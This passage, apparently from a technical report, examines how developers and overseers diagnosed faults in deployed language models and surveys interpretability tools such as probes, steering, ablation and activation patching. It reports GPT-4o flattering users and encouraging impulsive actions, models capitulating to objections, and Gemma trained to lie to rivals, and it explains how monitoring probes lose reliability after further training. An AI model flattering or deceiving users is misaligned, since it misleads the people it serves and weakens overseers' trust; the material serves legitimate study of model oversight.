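- Faulty token selection. New code in late August exposed a bug in the operation that finds the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

The token-selection bug existed before its symptoms appeared. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had also been masking a deeper bug in the compiler (the program that translates code for a particular chip). Bisection would have ended at the August change, and reverting that change was a sound repair even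 though the defect was in the compiler.

This bug was also hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers confirmed it on Claude Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3 they relied on user reports consistent with the bug, and for Sonnet 4 they could not reproduce it but reverted the code anyway. On 12 September, more than a month after the first complaints, Anthropic announced on its public status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

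The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 also had three causes. Besides the word limits, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March to reduce delays. It reversed this deliberate trade-off on 7 April because users preferred better answers. On 26 March it had released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

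Engineers took over a week to find and confirm this bug. Two unrelated experiments had made it hard to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Because the three changes affected different users on different dates, the complaints suggested a general, inconsistent decline.

### Faults in training signals

A training signal, such as a reward for responses that users like, is much more expensive to revert. Like training data, it acts only through the weights, so a developer who wants to test the effect of removing it has to train the model again without it.

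OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, caused it to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and recognised the fault by Sunday. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an "early assessment" that these changes had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the fault together. One of them was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been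 limiting flattery. This is plausible, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, but the company reports no training run with any of the changes left out. Testing every combination of just three changes would take eight training runs.

OpenAI had stronger evidence in a more trivial case. After it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. Mentions increased further with GPT-5.4, and staff noticed that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged nearly 80 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

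The Nerdy personality's system instruction told the model to use playful language, but this explained only part of the pattern. OpenAI staff then compared training responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses containing either word. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instruction, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the setting that OpenAI rewarded.

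OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. GPT-5.5 never had the personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. The company then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. A later model without the habit would support the diagnosis, but it would not show how much each change contributed.

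### A search that found no single cause

Developers sometimes cannot find a main cause for users' complaints. In autumn 2025, users reported that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had got worse around the launch of a new model on 15 September. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the search for a cause. Engineers removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off), tested each type of hardware and evaluated every version of the client program from 0.40 onwards. They also tested two months of prompt changes and compared the exact tokens that reached the model across months of software versions.

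The team found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, accuracy fell when a session was summarised repeatedly to save space, and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions made the model switch languages mid-answer. The team concluded that no single large issue explained the complaints.

This search missed one cause. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, traced slow performance to a security measure that reached users on 1 October. The measure deleted settings that programs launched by Codex needed to find fast mathematical and graphics-chip libraries, so those programs used slow ones without any warning. The fix cut the running time of a matrix calculation from 2.71 seconds to 0.239. Testing every version could expose the fault only if the test machine was set up like those of the affected users. The complaints had started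 about two weeks before the measure shipped, so it cannot explain all of them.

### Experiment, inference and missed signals

The evidence for these causes varies a good deal in strength:

| Fault | Time from release to remedy | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot | Removal of instruction lines, without published rates |
| Claude Code's word limits | 4 days | Removal of the line, with a 3% difference on one evaluation |
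| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 15 days | A confirmed bug in the code |
| Claude's misrouted requests | 30 days, until the fix began | Counts of misrouted requests, without a measure of the harm to answers |
| Claude's corrupted output | 8 days | Rollback of the configuration |
| Claude's faulty token selection | About 9 days on Haiku 3.5 | A short program that reproduces the error |
| GPT-4o's flattery | About 4 days | Rollback for the update as a whole, inference for its parts |
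| ChatGPT's goblins | At least 4 months | Inference from reward scores and word counts |
| Codex's missing libraries | 100 days | Reproduction, with timings before and after the fix |

Developers identified the cause most convincingly by experiment, where they could easily change one thing. For training signals, they inferred the cause instead of testing it, although a wrong diagnosis there would let the fault return in the next model.

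In most of these cases developers had no test that could tell the good version from the faulty one, and neither reverting nor bisection can work without one. OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery before it released the GPT-4o update. A trial with a small group of users went well, and OpenAI released the update although some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off. Anthropic's evaluations in 2025 did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. In 2026 the lost-reasoning bug passed human and automated code review, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Opus 4.7 later found the bug when Anthropic gave it the faulty change and the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. In both years, reports from users led Anthropic to the faults.

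### What an outsider could have established

An outside overseer who had kept a fixed set of test prompts could have shown that Claude or GPT-4o had changed. Users can also learn something from their own records. Maio's *Codex Got Better because Claude Code Got Weird* describes Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. Rare faults are harder to catch from outside. When misrouting affected 0.8% of requests, an auditor would have needed about 370 separate conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

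Users could have tested the lower reasoning effort as a cause themselves, because Claude Code lets them change that setting, but they could not reroute requests or remove a reward. The developer who found the missing libraries could inspect Codex's public client code and reproduce the fault on an ordinary computer.

Comparing a system's instructions before and after a change is a weaker way to find the cause of a fault. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's system instruction and compared it with the version used after the rollback, looking for a cause of the flattery. OpenAI blamed training. It had also changed the instruction as a temporary fix, so some of the differences may have been part of that fix.

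xAI had posted Grok's instructions online after an earlier incident (The Decoder, 2025), so outsiders could consult them. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) highlighted a recently added line instructing Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The next day, xAI named three other lines in its explanation. Published instructions are useful only if they match what the running system receives, and xAI said that its update had unexpectedly inserted the deprecated lines.

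Apart from the missing-libraries case, all these diagnoses come from the companies responsible for the faults. These companies chose which tests to describe and have commercial reasons to present a problem as understood and fixed. After Anthropic's 2026 account, Fortune (2026) quoted users who felt the company had dismissed their complaints for weeks, and one who did not trust the account. Companies are also less likely to publish failed investigations, and the Codex report is a rare exception. These cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often developers trace a fault to its cause.

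## Reading internal states with probes

Developers reached the diagnoses above by changing or inspecting things outside the model, but an overseer who can read the model's activations can also look for signs of a fault inside it. The usual tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property from those activations. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of work between 2016 and 2019 that used probes to test whether a layer contained information about grammar or sentence length. Researchers now train probes to detect lies, wrong answers and flattery.

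### Training a probe

1. Collect texts with a known label y, for instance 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.
2. Run the model on each text and save its activations h at one layer and one position, often the last token.
3. Find a list of weights w and a number b for which w·h + b is high when y is 1 and low when y is 0.
4. Test the result on texts that played no part in step 3.

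Here w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. Logistic regression, the most common method, turns this sum into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)). It chooses w and b to minimise the average of −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), which is large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong class. Most versions add a penalty for large weights. A simpler method, difference in means, involves no fitting and sets w to the average activations of one class minus those of the other. With either method, w is a direction, and w·h measures its strength in a given run.

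*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) applied this method to medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered each question ten times. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model had reasoned at length and had answered the same question correctly in at least six of its ten attempts. Liu saved the last token's activations, 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers, for 12,000 responses, then trained probes on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, rotating which fifth was held out. Keeping all responses to a question on the same side of the split lowered accuracy by less than a point, so the probe had not simply learned to recognise questions.

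### Controls

A probe's accuracy means little without something to compare it with. Liu's probe identified which wrong answers were overthinking with 71.6% accuracy, but two thirds of them were not, so a probe that always answered "no" would have scored 66.7%. The probe caught 34% of the overthinking cases and correctly cleared 90% of the others. The average of those two rates, called balanced accuracy, was 62.3%. (The paper's abstract gives 71.6% as the balanced figure, which is a mistake.)

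Researchers also retrain the probe on shuffled labels. If the procedure is sound, the probe should then do no better than guessing. Liu's probes sorted mistakes into three kinds with 51.5% accuracy using the true labels and 34.6% using shuffled ones, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Shuffling the labels matters most when researchers try many probes and report the best. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for activations that predict whether a model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They tested all 336 attention heads in the smallest of their eight models, and the best had an AUROC of 0.742, where 0.5 is guessing. With shuffled labels, the best of the 336 heads reached 0.742 or more about one time in twenty, so the result narrowly failed their test.

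In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a probe is learning a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's internal states. They give each word a random label and keep that label wherever the word appears, so a probe can score well on new sentences only by memorising each word's label. If a probe does nearly as well on this task as on the real one, its accuracy may reflect its own capacity to learn more than anything the model computed. Linear probes have less capacity to memorise than larger classifiers, which is one reason to prefer them.

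A low score also needs a control, because the procedure might be unable to find anything. Aamir and Bin Adil used the same procedure to look for a direction that separates conversations with an objection from those without one. The procedure scored 1.000 in all eight models, so a fault in it is unlikely to explain their low scores elsewhere.

### What a high score shows

A probe that passes these controls shows that a weighted sum of the activations separates the two classes on data like the test data. This establishes only correlation, the weakest of the five claims about control.

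Probes with different weights can score about equally well, so a high score does not identify a single set of important features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes for truthfulness with different penalties on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but only about 4 of the 30 most important features under the strongest penalty matched those of the probe trained with no penalty.

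The label may also be ambiguous. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. On ally trials the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials under a reference version of the prompt and another on ally trials under a reworded version. Under the reworded prompt, both were perfect on new ally trials. On the same rival trials, the reference probe ranked cases by truth with an AUROC of 0.986, while the other scored 0.080, an almost exactly reversed ranking. Ordinary held-out testing could not have distinguished the two, because the test data had the same ambiguity as the training data.

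### Two activations, one in use

Even a probe that measures the right property may read it from activations that have no effect on the behaviour. Suppose a model computes two numbers for each statement, h₁ and h₂, and both are +1 when the statement is true and −1 when it is false. The model answers "true" when h₁ is positive and never uses h₂. A probe on h₂ is right every time. For a true statement, interventions on the two numbers give these results:

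| | h₁ | h₂ | Probe on h₂ | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +1 | +1 | True | True |
| Set h₂ to −1 | +1 | −1 | False | True |
| Set h₁ to −1 | −1 | +1 | True | False |

Changing h₂ reverses only the probe's reading, and changing h₁ reverses only the answer. The probe's accuracy on unmodified runs cannot reveal this difference, because h₁ and h₂ always agree in those runs.

Giving the probe both numbers does not solve the problem. Suppose h₂ is three times as large, so it is +3 or −3. A logistic probe with a penalty on large weights will then weight h₂ three times as heavily as h₁, because a larger number can separate the classes with a smaller weight. An overseer who pushes the activations along the probe's direction must move them about 3.2 units to change the answer, whereas moving h₁ alone takes only 1. Most of the push changes h₂, which may disrupt another task that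 depends on h₂. Yet removing the direction entirely would set both numbers to zero and erase the signal the model uses. Removing a probe's direction can therefore change the behaviour even when the probe's largest weight is on an activation that has no effect on it.

### Features in the probe and features in use

Tiwari and colleagues found something similar in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer incorrectly and gave it factual statements to label true or false. A truth direction from earlier work separated true from false statements at layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers then took the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder and ranked them in two ways:

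- By alignment with the probe: the size of w·d, where d is the direction that the feature adds to the activations.
- By the model's sensitivity: how steeply the gap between its scores for "True" and "False" changes as the feature's strength changes.

The two rankings shared only 22 of their top 200 features, though chance would give just two or three. The researchers then ablated sets of features by subtracting them from the activations, and counted how often the answer changed. Removing 54 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 27% of answers. Removing 54 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

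The 27% is close to the best case. With smaller sets of 23 features and five different samples of data, the averages were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%. When the researchers chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%, a much narrower gap. Removing 96 shared features changed the most answers, 31%, but removing all 126 changed only 10%, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

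A comparison of sets of 16 features complicates the paper's title:

| How the researchers chose the 16 features | Answers changed | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading, including how active each feature is | 17.6% | 40% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 5% |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% | 16% |
| The model's sensitivity only | 5.4% | 6% |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

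The most effective set of features came from ranking them by both their alignment with the probe's direction and how strongly they were active. This set changed almost as many answers as removing the whole direction, which changed 18.1%. So the truth direction did affect the model's answers, but it would be a mistake to choose features by alignment alone, because a feature can align with the direction and still be nearly inactive on the relevant statements.

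The ablation also didn't make the model more honest. In a run on 800 statements, it changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder, so the size of the gap elsewhere is unknown.

### Readable faults that resist correction

An overseer who finds a direction for a fault can try to correct the fault by steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Liu tried this for overthinking in 29 configurations, varying the layer, the strength and how the direction was derived, on up to 1,273 test questions. None reliably improved accuracy. A typical configuration changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. The probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002), so steering only the questions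 where the probe was most confident would not have helped.

The reason differs from the one in the two-number example, because the overthinking direction did affect the answers. Steering changed between 38% and 56% of them in three conditions that Liu examined closely. Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. About 88% of the direction was common to all the kinds of mistake he studied. Liu suggests that the signal for the fault overlaps with activity the model needs for the task, though he allows that the direction may itself be part of correct reasoning. In either case, steering strongly enough to correct some answers also makes others wrong.

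A faulty set-up is an unlikely explanation, because the same code successfully steered the model's refusals. A small network trained to adjust the activations case by case also raised accuracy by 2.8 points; it corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. The result is therefore evidence against adding one fixed direction to every run, but more flexible interventions might still work.

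A stronger signal might do better, and Aamir and Bin Adil's study of capitulation gives some support to this idea. They asked models trivia questions and then objected to the correct answers with lines such as "Are you certain about that?" To find a direction, they compared activations before the model gave way with activations before it held firm, always within the same question so that difficulty could not explain the difference. They decided in advance to treat an AUROC of 0.70 as usable. Then they removed the direction in three models and measured how often each switched from a right answer to a wrong one:

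| Model | Direction's AUROC | Switches before removal | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the direction with the highest score had a detectable effect, and it removed about a quarter of the switches. The direction that scored 0.632 had passed the shuffled-label test, so statistical significance did not guarantee a detectable effect. The paper concludes that probe quality predicts causal relevance, but it has only three data points, each from a different model. The interval for the smallest model is also wide enough to include the effect found in Qwen2.5-7B. Testing Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 0.720, would have added a useful fourth point, but the researchers had reached their spending limit.

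The scores may be partly inflated. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of the attention heads in the first layer passed their individual shuffled-label thresholds, although the model has hardly begun to process the text at that stage. Those heads were probably responding to the wording of the objection, which differed between the cases the researchers compared.

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) report another null result, from Gemma 3 4B. They found a direction that distinguishes gains and losses a person has already cashed in from those still on paper, and it worked on new prompts. Human gamblers take different risks in the two situations. But across 648 prompts, steering the model along this direction did not change the median wager or the median appetite for risk at any strength. After adjustment for features of the prompt such as its topic and the sums involved, a reading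 one standard deviation stronger went with a wager only 5 Swiss francs higher, which was not a significant difference. Without the adjustment, the difference was 84 francs and significant.

This is weaker evidence that the model ignores the concept, because a similar intervention barely changed the model's answers about the concept. When the researchers asked the model directly whether an outcome was cashed in, strong steering raised the share of "yes" answers only from 14% to 20%. The steering may have been too weak, or applied in the wrong place, to test whether the concept affects wagers.

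### Causal probes

If a probe can put its weight on activations that later layers ignore, one remedy is to prevent it from using them. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) start from a formula for the effect of a small push v. They represent a concept by a set of words, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and measure its expression by the total probability q that the model gives them. Let J be the table of derivatives that says how each word's score responds to each activation, so that Jv is the change in the scores. The change in q is then approximately

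σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

where r is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others, and the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The paper gives the three factors names:

- Capacity, σ(Jv), is how much the push changes the output scores at all. For h₂ in the two-number example it is zero.
- Responsiveness, σ(r), equals √(q(1 − q)). It is 0.5 when q is 50% but only about 0.03 when q is 0.1%, so a push can do little for a concept that the context makes very unlikely.
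- Alignment, corr(r, Jv), is whether the push favours the concept's words over others. If it is negative, the push suppresses the concept.

The researchers tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of a push by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. Capacity was concentrated in a small part of the space. The median number of effective directions ranged from 23 to 47 across the models, out of several thousand. The directions found by ordinary probes had 38% more capacity than random directions, and those found by difference in means had 26% more than those found by the probes.

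To train what they call a causal probe, Shafran and Geva first compute which directions the output is most sensitive to, averaged over their example texts and over the next few tokens, and keep the top 128. Then they train a linear probe in the usual way, but after each training step they project its weights back onto those 128 directions.

The restriction lowered median accuracy at detecting a concept from 93.8% to 90.4%, but it improved steering by 118% in Gemma-2-9B, 57% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 23% in Mistral-7B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. These are median gains on a score that combines how well the text expresses the concept with how fluent it is, as judged by another language model. So a good deal of an ordinary probe's weight on unhelpful directions can be removed with only a small loss of detection accuracy.

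The practical gain is smaller than it appears from the percentages, because causal probes often did only about as well as difference in means, which needs no derivatives. Computing the derivatives also requires access to the weights. The method addresses only capacity. The push that best promotes a concept varied greatly between contexts, and a single direction cannot capture that variation. In the test, models also only had to bring up a topic in neutral text, which is easier than correcting a fault like overthinking without making other answers worse.

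### Monitoring and repair

A probe can be enough for monitoring, which requires only a reliable correlation. In work that Jayabahu cites, probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions detected new cases of strategic deception with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999.

A probe can become unreliable if the model changes after the overseer trains the probe. Jayabahu also cites a study in which probes' average score on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376 after further training of the models, even though that training did not target the probes. In his own game, he rewarded Gemma-2-9B for lying to rivals until it always did so. Probes trained only on ally trials then scored 0.006 on rival trials, and an overseer might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, but training them this way requires labelled examples of the model lying,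 which overseers may not have. The setting was also easy, since the prompt stated the secret value and the probe may have read a stored copy of it.

Another problem is that most of a probe's alarms can be false when the fault it detects is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 conversations it will flag 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

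Liu's medical probes show that a modest signal can still be useful. A probe trained to predict whether an answer was correct had an AUROC of only 0.610 on the test questions, but it outperformed the five other measures of uncertainty he could compute from a single answer. When the system withheld the 40% of answers that the probe rated least likely to be correct, accuracy on the remaining answers rose by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. This probe read the activations at the end of each response. A probe for overthinking that read them at the end of the prompt was barely better than chance, so the probes could flag a bad answer only after the model had written it.

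To choose what to change, the overseer still has to intervene on the probe's direction and measure the effect on both the fault and the rest of the behaviour. Liu proposes first measuring how much of the direction is specific to the fault, which takes little compute. This share was 99.9% for refusal, where steering worked, and at most 21% for overthinking, where it did not, but two cases are too few to establish a threshold. A fault that shows up in the activations does not have to be repaired there. Asking the same medical model each question ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points without changing its internal parameters, though it took ten times the compute.

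## Removing and transplanting internal activity

A probe can read information that the model never uses, so an overseer has to change activations during a run to learn which ones affect the behaviour. Researchers do this by ablation, which removes a component's activity, or by activation patching, which replaces it with activity from another run.

### Ablation

To ablate an attention head, a researcher overwrites its output before the later layers read it, then compares the model's answer with the answer from an untouched run. Something has to take the place of the missing output:

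- Zero ablation writes zeros.
- Mean ablation writes the component's average output over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation writes the output that the component produced on another prompt.

Zhang and colleagues write the effect as

ΔF = F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o)

where o is the component's normal output, õ is the replacement and F is a score for the model's answer. F is often a logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's.

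If ablating a head changes a model's answer, the change does not show which information the head was processing. For example, when a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect that the text is in English, that it is about a landmark and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a head may disturb all of these at once.

### Activation patching

Patching narrows the question by using two prompts that differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair the Colosseum prompt with "The Louvre is in":

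1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

Components that handle grammar do much the same on both prompts, so swapping their activity has little effect. Patching with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where the model represents the language of the text. A patching result therefore always depends on how the two chosen prompts differ.

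Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and its partner "corrupted". Copying clean activity into the corrupted run, known as denoising, tests whether that activity is enough to restore the behaviour. Causal tracing, a method for locating stored facts, uses denoising. Copying corrupted activity into the clean run, known as noising, tests whether the component's normal activity is necessary for the behaviour. Some datasets already contain suitable pairs. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, uses the preferred and rejected answers to the same question.

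### The share of the effect recovered

To compare components, researchers express the result of denoising as a share of the gap between the two runs:

share recovered = (F_patched − F_corrupted) / (F_clean − F_corrupted)

The share is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean score.

Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, investigated whether a small group of components makes code models prefer Python. Their score is the total probability of tokens that open code in another language minus the total for tokens that open Python code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored +0.848 on prompts with a PHP tag and −0.910 on matching prompts with a Python tag. When the researchers copied the outputs of three MLPs and one attention head from the PHP runs into the Python runs, the score rose to +0.500. The share recovered was

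(0.500 + 0.910) / (0.848 + 0.910) = 1.410 / 1.758 = 80%.

For noising, the share removed is (F_clean − F_patched) / (F_clean − F_corrupted). Some papers divide by F_clean alone, which can change the result substantially. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how models judge statements true or false. In Llama-3-8B, replacing one neuron's value with its value on a matching statement of the opposite kind reduced the model's margin for the correct verdict from 7.78 to 3.67. The paper attributes 53% of the effect to this neuron, dividing the fall of 4.11 by the clean margin of 7.78. Replacing all the model's activations in the same way would have changed the margin to −7.78, a fall of 15.56, of which the neuron accounts for only 26%.

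### Estimating a sweep with gradients

Testing each component takes a separate run. That is practical for the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers often study, but less so for the nearly 460,000 MLP neurons in Llama-3-8B.

Gradients offer a shortcut. A gradient gives the rate at which F changes with each activation, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for all of them. If a component has the value a in the run under study and a′ in the other run, then

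F(a′) − F(a) ≈ ∇F · (a′ − a).

Attribution patching uses two ordinary runs and one backward pass to estimate the effect of patching each component. The error grows roughly with the square of the change in activity, so the estimate is good for small changes and can be very poor for large ones.

Suppose the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^−a) and a is 4, which makes the probability 98.2%. Patching a to 0 would lower it to 50%, a fall of 48.2 points. The slope at 4 is 0.0177, so the gradient gives an estimated fall of 4 × 0.0177, or 7.1 points. The component determines the answer, but it looks minor because the curve is nearly flat there. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. Using the slopes at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 gives an estimate of 48.3 points, but requires four backward passes.

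Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, checked a related shortcut against real interventions. The shortcut adds up how strongly each attention head in a set pushes directly towards one answer, ignoring what later layers do with the head's output. Over 500 sets of heads in each of four conditions, this sum correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of ablating the set, and at 0.76 to 0.88 with the effect of patching it. That is accurate enough to shortlist heads but not to draw conclusions about them. Li and colleagues used the shortcut to cut 384 heads to 192, then ran real interventions on those.

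### When either part is enough, and when both are needed

Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B, and a researcher patches only A:

| | Corrupted A in a clean run | Clean A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | The behaviour survives | The behaviour returns |
| Both A and B are needed | The behaviour disappears | The behaviour stays absent |

If either A or B is enough to produce the behaviour, removing only one of them has no visible effect, as with the redundant parts described earlier. If both are needed, restoring only A has no visible effect because B is still corrupted.

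*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends combining the two kinds of patching for this reason. The combination works for both rows of the table but not for every arrangement of components. If any two of three components are enough to produce the behaviour, corrupting one has no effect because the other two still work, and restoring one has no effect because the other two are still corrupted. The researcher has to patch components in pairs to see an effect.

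A successful restoration can also mislead about which components produce an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because the neuron's clean value already reflects what the head did. Restoring the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is also corrupted. Restoring a component near the output may therefore recover most of an effect that earlier components produced. This applies to the Qwen result above, where all four components are in the model's last six layers. Path patching, which lets a change reach only one chosen later component, can help trace the earlier steps.

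### Backups and counterweights

Real models contain parts that can stand in for one another. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", and a few attention heads do most of the copying of the name. When researchers ablated these heads, other heads took over part of the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of another model in which the remaining components made up for about 70% of what a removed component had contributed. If the component had added 10 to the logit difference, ablating it would have lowered the difference by only 3.

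Backup heads are hard to find by removing one head at a time, because each does little while the main heads are active. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested another way to find the eight documented backups among the 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the three main ones. Ranking the heads by the effect of removing each from the intact model gave an AUROC of 0.60, close to guessing. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the main heads were removed gave 0.94. The method requires the researcher to already know which heads are the main ones.

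Researchers often call this compensation self-repair, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it can occur without the model reacting to damage. Suppose component A adds 10 to the logit difference, and a later component always subtracts 40% of whatever A adds. Removing A also removes the subtraction of 4, so the logit difference falls by 6 instead of 10. A researcher might conclude that the model repaired 4 points of damage, although the later component followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

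To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons in each of four models that account for much of the true-or-false verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal values to those for the opposite kind of statement, and measured what later units contributed at each step. The contribution of a unit that switched on in response to damage would stay the same at first and then jump, while that of a counterweight would change in proportion. They fitted straight lines to three of the steps and used them to predict two others, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 (1 is perfect). Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, 52 as counterweights and 16 by reinforcing the signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test also changed in proportion, and all seven were counterweights.

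This is good evidence that some of the apparent repair is present before any damage. It may not all be, since three of the GPT-2 heads did not fit and the main experiment covers one task with a one-word answer. The researchers also chose the 81 units because their weights promoted or suppressed words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights elsewhere may differ. Either way, an overseer should allow for the possibility that the effect of removing a component understates its contribution.

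### Replacement values that the model never meets

Setting a component to zero does not necessarily remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. A value of 2 would carry no information about truth. A value of 0 is below the value for false statements, so zeroing the neuron on a true statement signals falsehood more strongly than any false statement does. On a false statement, zeroing strengthens the correct signal.

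Mean ablation avoids this problem on average, but not for every prompt. If the neuron's value is 5 for a true statement and 4 for the false statement paired with it, replacing the 5 with the overall mean of 2 again goes far past the false value. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the data, not the experimenter, determine how strong each ablation is. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports a similar objection, that zeros and means both take a model too far from activations that could really occur.

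Activity copied from a real run can also be wrong for its new context. When Kumar and colleagues transplanted activity from C# prompts into Python prompts in CodeLlama-7B, the model favoured Python even more strongly. Patching early components one at a time had almost no effect, while patching many of the later ones pushed the model towards Python, whichever language the activity came from. The researchers suggest that activity from the middle of a C# function does not fit immediately after a Python tag, so the model defaults to its most confident prediction. All five of their statistically significant results in the wrong direction came from searches that had failed to find a small group of components and kept every candidate. An overseer could easily mistake such a result for evidence that the patched components suppress C#.

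### Budgets, prompts and metrics

Kumar and colleagues also show that a finding can depend on how many components are searched. They ranked components by the effect of mean ablation, kept the top few as candidates, and searched these for a small group that preserved most of the effect. They then tested whether the group had more effect than random groups of the same size. With 12 candidates, only 1 of 15 combinations of model and language passed the test, CodeLlama-7B with Rust. With 40 candidates, that combination and five others passed. An earlier version of the study used 12 candidates and concluded that no small group controlled the preference.

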